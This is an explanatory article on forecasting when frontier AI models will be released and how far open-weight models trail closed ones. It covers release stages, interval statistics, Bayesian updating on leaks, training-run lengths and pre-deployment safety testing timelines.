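# Forecasting frontier AI release dates and the gap between open-weight and closed models

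## What counts as a frontier model, an open-weight model and a release

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest capability available when it comes out. In late 2026 the best-known examples are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and images and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. A small number of companies build them, most of them in the United States and China, and newer versions often follow within a few months. Some companies let outsiders use a model only through a service, while others publish the model itself as a file that anyone can copy. Forecasters try to predict when new models of both kinds will come out and how far apart their capabilities will be.

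### Open weights and open source

A language model is a long list of numbers, which developers call parameters or weights. During training, software repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's outputs, and the finished numbers determine how the model responds to a request. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The file takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

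With a closed model, the developer keeps the model's parameters private. Users send requests through an app or an application programming interface (API, the channel other software uses), and computers belonging to the developer or a partner send back the answers. The developer can change the model, raise its price or switch it off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, run them on their own machines and retrain them on their own data. The developer gives up most of its control because nobody can recall copies others have downloaded.

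A model that anyone can download may still need more hardware than people have at home. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, so most people will use K3 through a hosting company. Willison noted that on the day the weights came out, seven providers were already selling access to K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models.

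"Open source" is a stronger claim than "open-weight". In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Nathan Lambert (2026) reserves the term for models whose developers publish the training data and code along with the weights, so that others can replicate, modify or study the work. Lambert treats openness as a spectrum and places Nvidia's Nemotron models partway along it, because Nvidia publishes much of their training data but not all. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none came with the data recipe it requires. Some companies worry that a developer could have compromised a model's output, and Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) explains that current techniques cannot rule this out without access to the training data.

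Open-weight models also differ in their licences. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses the permissive MIT licence, which lets people use, modify and sell the model as long as they keep the licence notice. Under Moonshot's own terms for K3, a company that sells access to AI models as a service and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Lambert does not count such custom licences as open source, and Willison credits Moonshot with writing "open weight" in its materials. But the Beijing Municipal Government's notice, *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, used "open-source" before the public could download the weights. A forecast question about an "open-source" model could therefore resolve to no even if the weights are public.

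### Developers and models in December 2026

Meta's Llama models were the most prominent open-weight models until January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Other Chinese companies followed with open-weight models, and by the end of 2025, according to Understanding AI, the best Chinese ones were better than any American one. American companies, most recently Amazon, have since released stronger open-weight models, but the best one is still Chinese.

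| Developer | Leading or newest model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed |
| Google (US) | Gemini 4 | Closed |
| Meta (US) | Muse Wonder | Closed; Meta also offers the open-weight Muse Spark Open |
| SpaceXAI (US) | Grok 4.7 | Closed |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen4-Max Preview | Closed, by subscription; many older Qwen models are open-weight |
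| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight |
| Z.ai, also called Zhipu (China) | GLM-5.3 | Open-weight |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Open-weight |
| Tencent (China) | Hy4 | Preview weights out; final weights promised in November |
| Amazon (US) | Ergo | Open-weight |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral Large 4 | Open-weight |
| Thinking Machines (US) | Inkling 2 Small | Open-weight |

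The terms "open" and "closed" describe models better than they describe companies. OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed but have published the weights of weaker ones. In August 2026, Alibaba said it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a first for its top "Max" line. Its next top model, Qwen4-Max Preview, came out in November with no stated plan to publish its weights, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, a Korean comparison of that month's Chinese releases. A forecaster who assumes that a company will repeat its last decision can therefore be wrong about whether it will publish a model's weights.

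Which model leads depends on the measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 was first overall with 368, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model with 337, and Ergo was the best American open-weight model with 323. Arena ranks models by the votes of people who compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported that in the last week of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first in Arena's overall table and Fable 5.2 was eighth, though Fable 5.2 led the separate table for building web pages. The definition of a frontier model therefore says "at or near" the highest capability. It also says "available" because, as Raschka points out, the laboratories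 may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so outsiders can date only the public frontier.

Whether the best open-weight models count as frontier models is partly subjective. Moonshot called K3 "Open Frontier Intelligence" in the title of its launch post, but conceded there that K3's overall performance trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest closed models. A question about "the next frontier model" therefore needs to name the developers that count or set a minimum score.

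### The stages of a release

A model goes through several stages before the public can use it, and outsiders can usually date only the later ones. The first is the main training run, in which the model learns from a very large dataset on thousands of chips. Companies seldom say when this run starts or finishes.

Developers next train the model further on chosen examples and scored tasks, which can produce a new release without a new main run. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an upgraded K3 on which Moonshot spent much more computing power at this stage, according to a company statement reported in The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It reached the public 99 days after K3. During this further training, developers also test what the model can do and what harm it could help someone do. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot left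 cybersecurity data out of K3.1 Pro's training to limit malicious use, and the final version solved 81% of the problems in one hard security test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. Test results can lead a developer to postpone or restrict a release.

Staff often use a model well before customers see it. Moonshot AI says that late in K3's development, an early version was already doing most of the team's kernel optimisation (speeding up the low-level programs that run on AI chips). A capability can therefore be in use inside a company for some time before any date that a forecaster could record.

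In a limited preview, the developer gives access only to selected customers or testers. A product with "preview" in its name may still be open to the public. Anyone who buys one of Alibaba's monthly plans can use Qwen4-Max Preview, though Alibaba has given no date for a finished version. A model ordinarily counts as generally released once the public can use it, so Qwen4-Max Preview probably qualifies. It would not qualify under a forecasting question that excludes previews.

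The announcement is the developer's public statement that the model exists. It may come on the day of general release, or earlier, with only a promise of access. An open-weight model also has a weights date, when people can first download the parameters.

The later stages do not always come in this order or on separate days. Amazon introduced Ergo and published its weights on the same day, 1 December. Tencent published weights for a preview of Hy4 in August under a permissive licence, then launched the finished model in November with its weights still to come. A question about when Hy4's weights came out therefore needs to specify the preview or the finished model.

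### The release dates of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 shows how far the dates of one model can spread even when the developer keeps its promises.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Moonshot announced K3 and opened it to the public through its apps and API, promising the weights by 27 July |
| About 20 July | Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity |
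| 27 July | Moonshot published the weights, the licence and a 47-page technical report |

The question "Will Moonshot release Kimi K3 by 20 July 2026?" would resolve yes if "release" means public access to the service and no if it means publication of the weights. News reports would not have settled the matter. Fortune (2026) described K3 on launch day as the largest open-weight model available, eleven days before anyone could download it, while a Hindustan Times article from the same month called it "not yet open-weight". The launch date also varies between sources. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* gives 17 July, possibly because of time zones, since Beijing is twelve hours ahead of New York in summer. A one-day difference can change the answer to a question with a midnight deadline.

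Moonshot followed the same pattern with K3.1 Pro. It opened the service on 23 October, promised the weights by 4 November and published them that day. Both models' weights therefore came out on the deadline, eleven days after the service opened for K3 and twelve days after for K3.1 Pro. Two releases from one company are limited evidence, but they suggest that Moonshot's deadline for publishing weights is also the likely release date.

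These gaps affect the release interval, meaning the number of days between one qualifying release and the next. The interval from K3 to K3.1 Pro is 99 days if both dates are service launches and 100 days if both are weights dates. Mixing the two gives either 88 days (K3's weights to K3.1 Pro's service) or 111 days (K3's service to K3.1 Pro's weights). Comparisons with closed models also depend on which date is used. Raschka counts from weights dates and finds K3 95 days behind the closed frontier at release, but counting from the service launch would reduce that to 84. Either date is defensible, as long as the forecaster uses it throughout.

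### Who needs these forecasts

People who defend computer systems have perhaps the most urgent use for these forecasts. The research organisation Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its research on the subject, also puts open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, so defenders have about that long to prepare once a closed model shows a new skill. Regulators need to act before a model's weights are published, because a rule about who may obtain them does little afterwards. In July, according to the Hindustan Times, some American officials wanted to slow the spread of Chinese models by putting their makers on trade blacklists, and China's government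 was considering limits on foreigners' access to its technology. The same article gives an average cost per test task of $2.75 for Claude Fable 5, $0.95 for K3 and $0.04 for DeepSeek's most capable system, so a company about to sign a long contract for a closed model would like to know how soon a cheaper one will do the same work. Many companies also began to examine how much they depended on a single supplier after an intervention by the American government made Fable unavailable worldwide for three weeks.

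All of them address versions of the same two questions: when the next frontier model will come out, and how far behind it the open-weight models will be.

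## Estimating a launch date from past release intervals

The simplest evidence about when a company will release its next model is the time between its past releases. A forecaster chooses the event to predict, decides which past releases count as the same kind of event, lists their dates and calculates the days between them. The average interval gives a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in comparable past cases, which the forecaster uses to estimate the probability that the next release will come before a deadline. Later evidence, such as signs of testing or prices on prediction markets, can raise or lower that probability.

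### Choosing the event

A forecasting question can cover any flagship from a company, meaning one of its main general-purpose models, or a single named model. In autumn 2026, OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the release after internal safety tests, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026). It released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. A question about any new OpenAI model by the end of October would have resolved to yes, and one about GPT-6.1 Astra to no. A later deadline would probably not have changed the second answer, because OpenAI's next Astra model was GPT-6.2.

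Companies also skip version numbers without cancelling a model. Anthropic followed Claude Opus 4.5 with 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, so a forecaster who always added 0.1 to the last number would have named the next Opus model correctly three times out of five. Anthropic also updated Claude Fable 5 to 5.1 and then 5.2, which brings the total to five out of seven. If a model line has a 64% chance of getting a new version before the deadline, the chance of a new version with the expected name is about 0.64 × 5/7, or 46%.

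### Intervals for the industry and for single companies

In *The Release Clock*, the newsletter writer Segreto (2026) counted 67 flagship releases of text and reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The count runs from 14 March 2023, when GPT-4 and the first Claude came out, to 16 July 2026, when Kimi K3 came out. It excludes image and video models, as well as embedding models (which turn text into numbers for search), and treats multiple models launched by one company on the same day as a single release.

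| Period | Releases | Average interval, all seven companies | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8 | 38 days | – | – |
| 2024 | 12 | 29 days | 116 days | 103 days |
| 2025 | 24 | 14 days | 55 days | 52 days |
| 2026, to 16 July | 23 | 8 days | 29 days | 35 days |

The average interval between releases across the industry can shrink even if no company speeds up. Two companies that each release a model every 60 days together average one every 30 days. If four more companies join them at the same pace, the combined average falls to ten days. Segreto calls this a composition effect and treats the intervals for single companies as the better guide. Those intervals also fell, so part of the acceleration is real.

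The two leaders account for about half of the releases behind the 2026 figure. One averages a release every 29 days and the other every 35 days, which together makes one every 16 days. For the industry to average one every eight days, the other five companies must have produced about as many between them, or roughly one each every 80 days. A forecaster who used the eight-day figure to predict the next release from one of those five would underestimate the average interval by a factor of about ten.

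### Checking the dates against developers' own pages

The release dates below support Segreto's figure for Anthropic. They come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), except for the last two, which come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) and CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* (2026).

| Date | Anthropic release | Days since the previous one |
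|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | – |
| 5 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 73 |
| 17 February | Sonnet 4.6 | 12 |
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 | 58 |
| 28 May | Opus 4.8 | 42 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | 12 |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | 21 |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | 24 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | 39 |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | 21 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | 48 |

The five intervals from 5 February to 30 June span 145 days, an average of exactly 29 days. Extending the list to 9 November gives nine intervals and an average of 31 days. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* also mentions a Sonnet 5.5 without giving its date. If Sonnet 5.5 came out between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, the average falls to 28 days.

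OpenAI's 35 days is harder to reproduce. Epoch AI dates GPT-5.3 Codex to 5 February 2026, GPT-5.4 to 5 March and GPT-5.5 to 23 April, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) puts GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Those intervals are 28, 49 and 77 days, with an average of 51, so Segreto presumably counted some smaller releases as well. Since then OpenAI has released models faster:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI release | Days since the previous one |
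|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 family | 77 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 56 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 19 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | 27 |
| Between 9 November and early December | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 14 to 40 |

The last row is a range because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new model with Claude Fable 5.2, which was not public before 9 November. OpenAI has averaged a release every 25 to 30 days since July if every row is counted, or every 62 to 75 days if only its most capable model each time is counted (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra).

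A developer's date can still differ from the date of general release. OpenAI's changelog lists GPT-6 Astra under 3 September, but on that day the model was going only to "a limited set of organizations", according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). Business and Pro subscribers got it a day later and Plus subscribers a few hours after them, according to 9to5Mac's *GPT-6*. The gap was much longer for OpenAI's o3, which Epoch AI's table lists as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Access can also be interrupted after release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended access three days later and restored it on 1 July. The launch still counts as a general release, but a question that required the model to be available on 30 June would have resolved to no.

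All eleven Anthropic launches in the table fell on weekdays, so a question that closes on a Sunday effectively closes on the Friday before.

### Turning an average interval into a probability

The simplest model assumes that a release is equally likely on every day, however long ago the last one was. Call the average interval m and the time until the deadline t, both in days. Divide t into n short, equal periods. The chance of a release in any one of them is about t/(mn), so the chance of getting through all of them without a release is (1 − t/(mn))ⁿ. As the periods get shorter, this approaches exp(−t/m), where exp is the exponential function. The probability of at least one release before the deadline is therefore:

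P = 1 − exp(−t/m)

With Anthropic's m of 29 days, the probability of a release within 14 days is 1 − exp(−14/29), or 38%. Within 30 days, it is 64%. For the industry, with an m of eight days, the 14-day probability is 83%.

If the average interval is 29 days, half of all waits under this model are shorter than 20 days and 37% are longer than 29 days. A few long waits pull up the average, which is not the most likely release date.

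The model also assumes that the chance of a release doesn't depend on how long ago the last one was. After 20 days without a release, the chance of one in the next 14 days is still 38%. This assumption is reasonable for a stream of releases from many companies that plan separately, because one company's recent launch is weak evidence of when another will be ready. It is less reasonable for a single company, which has to train, test and prepare each new version and is unlikely to replace a flagship the day after launching it.

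### Allowing for a regular schedule

An Erlang distribution describes a more regular process. With a shape of 3, it treats each interval as three consecutive stages, and the release comes when the third ends. Each stage has the same constant rate of ending and lasts, on average, a third of the mean interval. The stages need not match real steps in development. Using three stages instead of one makes very short and very long intervals rarer without changing the average.

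The probability of no release by day t is:

S(t) = exp(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2), where x = 3t/m

With m at 29, S(20) is 0.658 and S(34) is 0.318. If 20 days have passed without a release, the chance of none in the next 14 days is 0.318/0.658, or 48%. The chance of a release in those 14 days is therefore 52%.

| Days since the last release | Chance of one in the next 14 days, constant rate | Same, Erlang with shape 3 |
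|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 18% |
| 20 | 38% | 52% |
| 40 | 38% | 62% |

The constant rate gives a higher launch probability than the Erlang model just after a launch and a lower one after a long wait. To choose between them, a forecaster can divide the standard deviation of the past intervals by their average. This ratio is about 1 for a constant rate and about 0.58 for an Erlang process with shape 3. Anthropic's nine release intervals between February and November 2026 have a ratio of 0.54, which favours the Erlang model, though nine are too few to be conclusive.

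Single product lines are even more regular. The five intervals between Opus models are 73, 70, 42, 57 and 60 days, with a ratio of 0.20. Moonshot's main Kimi releases, from K2 Thinking in November 2025 to K3.1 Pro in October 2026, are 82, 83, 87 and 99 days apart. The earlier Kimi dates come from Epoch AI's table. For a series this regular, adding the average interval to the last release date works better than either formula. This puts the next Kimi model at about 19 January 2027, and the shortest and longest past intervals give a range from 13 to 30 January.

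Anthropic's launch dates show how the choice of statistical model affects a forecast. Suppose that on 5 December 2026 someone asks whether the company will launch another Opus or Fable model by the end of the year. The average interval between launches since February, excluding Sonnet models, is 40 days. Fable 5.2 launched 26 days ago, and 26 days remain in the year. The constant-rate model gives a 48% chance of another launch in that time, and the Erlang model gives 64%. The Erlang figure is probably the better starting point because Anthropic's launches have been so regular.

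By 5 December, 74 days had passed since Opus 5.5, slightly longer than any of the five earlier Opus intervals. The next Opus may be close, or Anthropic may have changed its schedule and put the effort into Fable. The Erlang formula allows only for the first possibility, so the probability it gives for an imminent release keeps rising as the wait gets longer. A forecaster who had applied it to GPT-6.1 Astra would have grown steadily more confident that a release was near, even though OpenAI had already cancelled the model.

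### How the counting rule changes the answer

People who count releases disagree about what to count, and their results can differ by a factor of ten. LLM Gateway, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, labels some of those models as flagships. Its *AI models released in 2023* lists three flagships and its *AI models released in 2024* lists 36, a twelvefold rise. Segreto's counts for the same years are eight and 12, a rise of 50%. LLM Gateway lists only models it offers, so old ones that nobody sells any more may be missing, which would exaggerate the growth. It also uses the flagship label loosely. The 70 flagships in its *AI models released in 2026* include Grok Imagine Image 2.0, an image generator.

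Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) gives a broader count, covering 223 releases from ten developers since 2018. A search company's software compiled the report from public trackers without human review. A much stricter count in the same report includes only the 27 models that took the outright lead on one benchmark index.

| Counting rule | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to July |
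|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every tracked model, ten developers (Keenable) | 17 days | 7 days | 4 days | 4 days |
| Flagships, seven developers (Segreto) | 38 days | 29 days | 14 days | 8 days |
| New benchmark leaders, average of the last five intervals at the end of the period (Keenable) | – | 147 days | 16 days | 28 days |

In 2026 the bottom row rose while Segreto's count kept falling, which means companies were releasing flagships more often but a new leader appeared less often than at the end of 2025. A forecaster predicting when a new model will top a ranking should therefore use the intervals between record-setting models, even though there are few of them. Epoch AI keeps a dated list of record-setting models on its own capability scale. Its first four entries, from o1-mini in September 2024 to o3 in April 2025, are 96, 104 and 16 days apart.

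Other rules fall between these. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, drew up a timeline in May 2026 that included only models scoring at least three points above their predecessors on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic and OpenAI Accelerate Breakthrough Model Gains* (2026). *Visual reference for frontier large language models*, a chart on the forum LessWrong, separates new models from updates mainly by how the developer markets them. That rule is easy to apply, but it lets a company change its release rate by renaming its updates.

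Even a sensible rule can give a wrong estimate if the person applying it misses a release. Segreto wrote in July 2026 that Meta had released no frontier language model since Llama 4 in April 2025. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence*, a June 2026 study of five companies, came to the same conclusion and put Meta's current rate at zero. But Epoch AI's table lists Meta's Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, with a score of 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. GPT-5.4, then a month old, scored 156.1, so Muse Spark was a frontier model by any ordinary definition. Perhaps both studies missed it because Meta had dropped the Llama name.

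A rate of zero makes the formula return a probability of zero at every deadline, so a forecaster who relied on either study would have ruled out a company that had released a model within the previous three or four months. Checking each company's news page for unfamiliar names takes a few minutes and would have caught the mistake.

The safest way to decide which releases to count is to follow the question's resolution criteria, the written rules that determine whether it ends in yes or no. SwiftAlerts counted only major versions and put Anthropic at six releases a year, or one every 61 days. That is twice Segreto's interval, partly because SwiftAlerts averaged over the previous twelve months, when Anthropic released models less often. With m at 61, the chance of a release within 30 days is 39% instead of 64%. The 64% estimate is closer if the question counts a new Sonnet model as a release,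 and the 39% estimate is closer if it requires a new top model.

### Small samples and changing schedules

Segreto's average of 29 days between Anthropic releases is based on five intervals. If releases come at a constant rate, the 80% confidence interval for the true average is 18 to 60 days, which puts the chance of a release within 14 days between 21% and 54%. Adding the four intervals since June narrows the range for the average only to 21 to 51 days.

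A forecaster can account for this uncertainty by averaging over all the plausible release rates. With n past intervals that add up to T days, the chance of no release in the next t days becomes (T/(T + t))ⁿ. For Anthropic's first five intervals, this lowers the chance of a release within 14 days only from 38% to 37%. The effect is larger for long waits, where the chance of going more than 90 days without a release doubles from 4.5% to about 9%.

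Older intervals would enlarge the sample, but companies have changed their pace too much for the older data to be useful. Anthropic's average interval between releases was four times as long in 2024 as in early 2026. Extrapolating the trend is also risky. Segreto calculated that if Anthropic's interval kept halving every year, the company would be releasing a model every day by about 2031, but doubted that this would happen. Part of the earlier drop came from companies releasing improvements in small steps instead of saving them for an annual flagship, a change they can make only once.

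The months since then support the doubt. A smooth yearly halving would have brought Anthropic's average interval down to about 21 days in the second half of 2026. The four intervals from 30 June to 9 November average 33 days, or 26 if Sonnet 5.5 is counted. OpenAI's pace has varied even more. In early September, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* described the company as having fallen behind its rivals' pace, but OpenAI released four more models by the end of October. The last six to nine months of one company's release dates are probably the best compromise between a large sample and a recent one.

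Release dates also depend on what competitors do, which neither formula includes. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December after an urgent internal push to respond, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’*. GPT-5.2 came 28 days after GPT-5.1, which came 98 days after GPT-5.

How often this happens is less clear. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released models within two days of each other three times, on 5 February, in the first days of September and on 22 September. Given how many models each company released, one or two of these pairs would be likely by chance, so the dates alone are weak evidence that the companies time their launches in response to each other. A forecaster might raise the odds of a launch a little after a rival's launch, and more if there are reports of a response like OpenAI's.

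### Whether faster releases show that AI is improving itself

In June 2026 Mollick (2026) suggested that release intervals could show whether a company is using AI to help improve AI, which would be more important than predicting launch dates. Mollick argued that companies that can do this even in a limited way should ship products and models faster and faster, and thought this was already happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but at no other company.

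SwiftAlerts tested the claim a day later. It counted 44 major releases by five companies since the start of 2023 and calculated each company's rolling four-quarter total, so a rising total would mean acceleration.

| Company | Releases since early 2023 | Rate per year, second quarter of 2026 | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 | Roughly tripled |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 | More than doubled |
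| Google | 8 | 4 | Flat, then a burst in spring 2026 |
| Meta | 7 | 0 (1 with Muse Spark) | Falling |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 2 | Steady |

The pattern matches Mollick's description, but it rests on few releases. Anthropic's rate rose from about two releases a year to six. If eight releases fell at random across two years, six or more would land in the second year about 14% of the time. Segreto's larger count makes it fairly safe to say that both companies sped up, but it doesn't show why.

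SwiftAlerts lists other possible causes, including more funding, better management and a decision to ship more often. Segreto attributes part of the trend to the last of these. AI is also a plausible cause. Anthropic's engineers use the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to write the software that trains and tests the next Claude, and OpenAI uses its own tool, Codex, in the same way. Each model may therefore help its developer finish the next one sooner, though the models do not change themselves between versions.

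If that were the main cause, other companies that use their models in this way should be speeding up too. But the interval between Kimi releases has grown from 82 days to 99, even though Moonshot's team was already using an early Kimi K3 for kernel optimisation. Moonshot may have used the time saved to make a bigger improvement, or a shortage of chips may have held it back. In either case, the release dates did not reveal that AI was speeding up part of the work.

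More frequent releases can also bring smaller improvements. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest ECI score rose at a steady rate of about 14 points a year. If capability rises steadily while releases become more frequent, each release must add less on average. GPT-5.1 scored 149.7, slightly below the 150.0 that GPT-5 scored three months earlier, yet most lists count it as a full release.

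Evidence about how developers work bears more directly on Mollick's idea. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how people at the company first wrote all the code themselves, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and later used agents that write and edit whole files. To judge whether AI is speeding up AI research, a forecaster should look at records like that and at how much each new model improves on the last. The cause of the recent pace of releases matters less for estimating a launch date, as long as that pace continues.

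## Updating the estimate on signs from training, testing and leaks

The base rate is a 38% chance that Anthropic will release a model within 14 days, assuming the next model is typical. Evidence about the model itself, such as a report that its training has finished, can show whether the wait is likely to be shorter or longer than usual. The forecaster raises or lowers the estimate for each new sign, depending on how much more or less often that sign appears before a launch than at other times.

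### Calculating an update

Suppose that 380 of 1,000 two-week periods include a launch, and that an unreleased model's name turns up in an app's code just before 40% of those periods and 10% of the other 620. The name then turns up before 152 periods with a launch and 62 without one. When a forecaster sees it, the chance of a launch in the next two weeks is 152/214, or 71%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer more quickly:

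New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the sign if a launch is near, divided by the chance of seeing it if no launch is near. Here the old odds are 0.38/0.62, or 0.61, and the likelihood ratio is 40/10, or 4. Multiplying them gives new odds of 2.45, which is a probability of 2.45/3.45, or 71%.

A rumour that circulates before every launch is not evidence of a launch if it also circulates in every fortnight without one, because its ratio is 1. The absence of a sign can also be evidence. In the example, the name is absent from 228 periods with a launch and 558 without one, so not finding it lowers the chance of a launch from 38% to 29%.

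The ratio also depends on the deadline. News that a main training run has just ended makes a launch within six months more likely. It probably makes a launch within a week less likely, because the developer still has to train the model further and test it.

### New computing clusters and longer training runs

The earliest public sign is usually a new cluster, a large group of linked chips that a developer can use for one training run. GPT-6 Astra was the first model trained on more than 100,000 chips at the Stargate data centre in Texas, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI was running early training jobs there by September 2025, about a year before Astra came out, and it released everything from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 in between. The cluster was a good sign that a larger model would come eventually, but it was almost no help in predicting the month of release.

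New chips are an equally loose guide. Epoch AI looked at five recent chip designs that developers no longer use for frontier training. The last frontier model trained on each design came out a median of 3.9 years after the chip. Companies also use new clusters for experiments and for serving customers, so a cluster that has just come online may not be training a frontier model.

Once a main training run starts, its length limits how soon the model can appear. Epoch AI estimated from 38 models released since 2020 that frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. It also argued that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of resources.

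A team that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start training now, or wait for better algorithms and chips and train for less time. If the team fixes its algorithms and chips on the first day, the value of a run lasting L years is proportional to L × exp(−gL), where g is the yearly rate at which algorithms and chips improve. This value is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing for the same money. With those estimates, g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

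If the trend continues, frontier runs will reach this limit around May 2027, though Epoch AI's range is August 2025 to September 2029. Working back along the trend gives a typical run length of about seven and a half months in December 2026.

The limit would be lower if research has sped up. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length for a training run falls to 5.7 months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi describes a November 2026 report on Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If better algorithms explain much of that speedup, training runs may already have stopped getting longer.

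These figures mainly help forecasters rule out early dates. A main run that starts on 1 January 2027 and lasts seven and a half months ends in mid-August, so the model is unlikely to reach the public before autumn. But few releases need a new main run. Anthropic can't fit a run of that length between launches 29 days apart, so most of its releases must come from overlapping runs or from further training of an existing model. Training length therefore helps predict when a new generation of models will arrive, but it is almost no help in predicting a company's next release.

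### From the end of training to release

Weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the public announcement, according to Epoch AI. GPT-4 took about seven months, from August 2022 to March 2023. The delay seems to have been shorter for more recent models. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the company gave the model to a small number of partners 42 days later, on 7 April.

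Outsiders learned about Mythos before its release because a wrong setting in Anthropic's publishing system left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to anyone, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). The documents included drafts of a launch post announcing that the company had finished training the model. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing a new model with selected customers. The leak was about as reliable as one can be, since the documents were Anthropic's own and the company admitted that they were real. Mythos Preview reached Anthropic's partners 11 days after The Decoder described the drafts.

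A forecaster could still have drawn the wrong conclusion from the leak. Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. A question about general release by the end of April would have resolved to no, even though the leak was accurate. The leaked drafts had described a slow rollout beginning with a few early customers, so people who read past the news that training had finished had reason to doubt an early general release.

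The same article reported that OpenAI had finished pretraining, the main training run, on a model codenamed "Spud". Twenty-seven days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5. But the article did not identify which product Spud would become, so a forecaster in March could not have known whether it was the next release or a later one.

A developer may also keep a finished model for its own use. According to Thezvi's post on METR's findings, AI companies have internal models stronger than their public ones. As companies get more value from using models in their own research, the end of training becomes a weaker sign that customers will soon get access.

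### When outside testers get access

Developers often ask outside organisations to test models for dangerous abilities before launch. Besides METR, the testers include the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the published dates with help from Claude Opus 4.6 and some manual checking. Most of the dates come from METR's reports and from system cards, which are developers' documents describing a model's tests and risks.

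| Model | Earliest dated step | Time from that step to launch | Documented testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI starts recruiting outside experts | About 7 months | Not stated |
| GPT-4o | Outside experts get access | About 2.5 months | Continued after launch |
| o1-mini | METR gets access | 15 days | 12 days |
| GPT-5 | METR gets access | 28 days | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI gets access | 7 days | Less than a week |
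| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR gets access | 15 days | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI starts testing | 11 days | 8 days |
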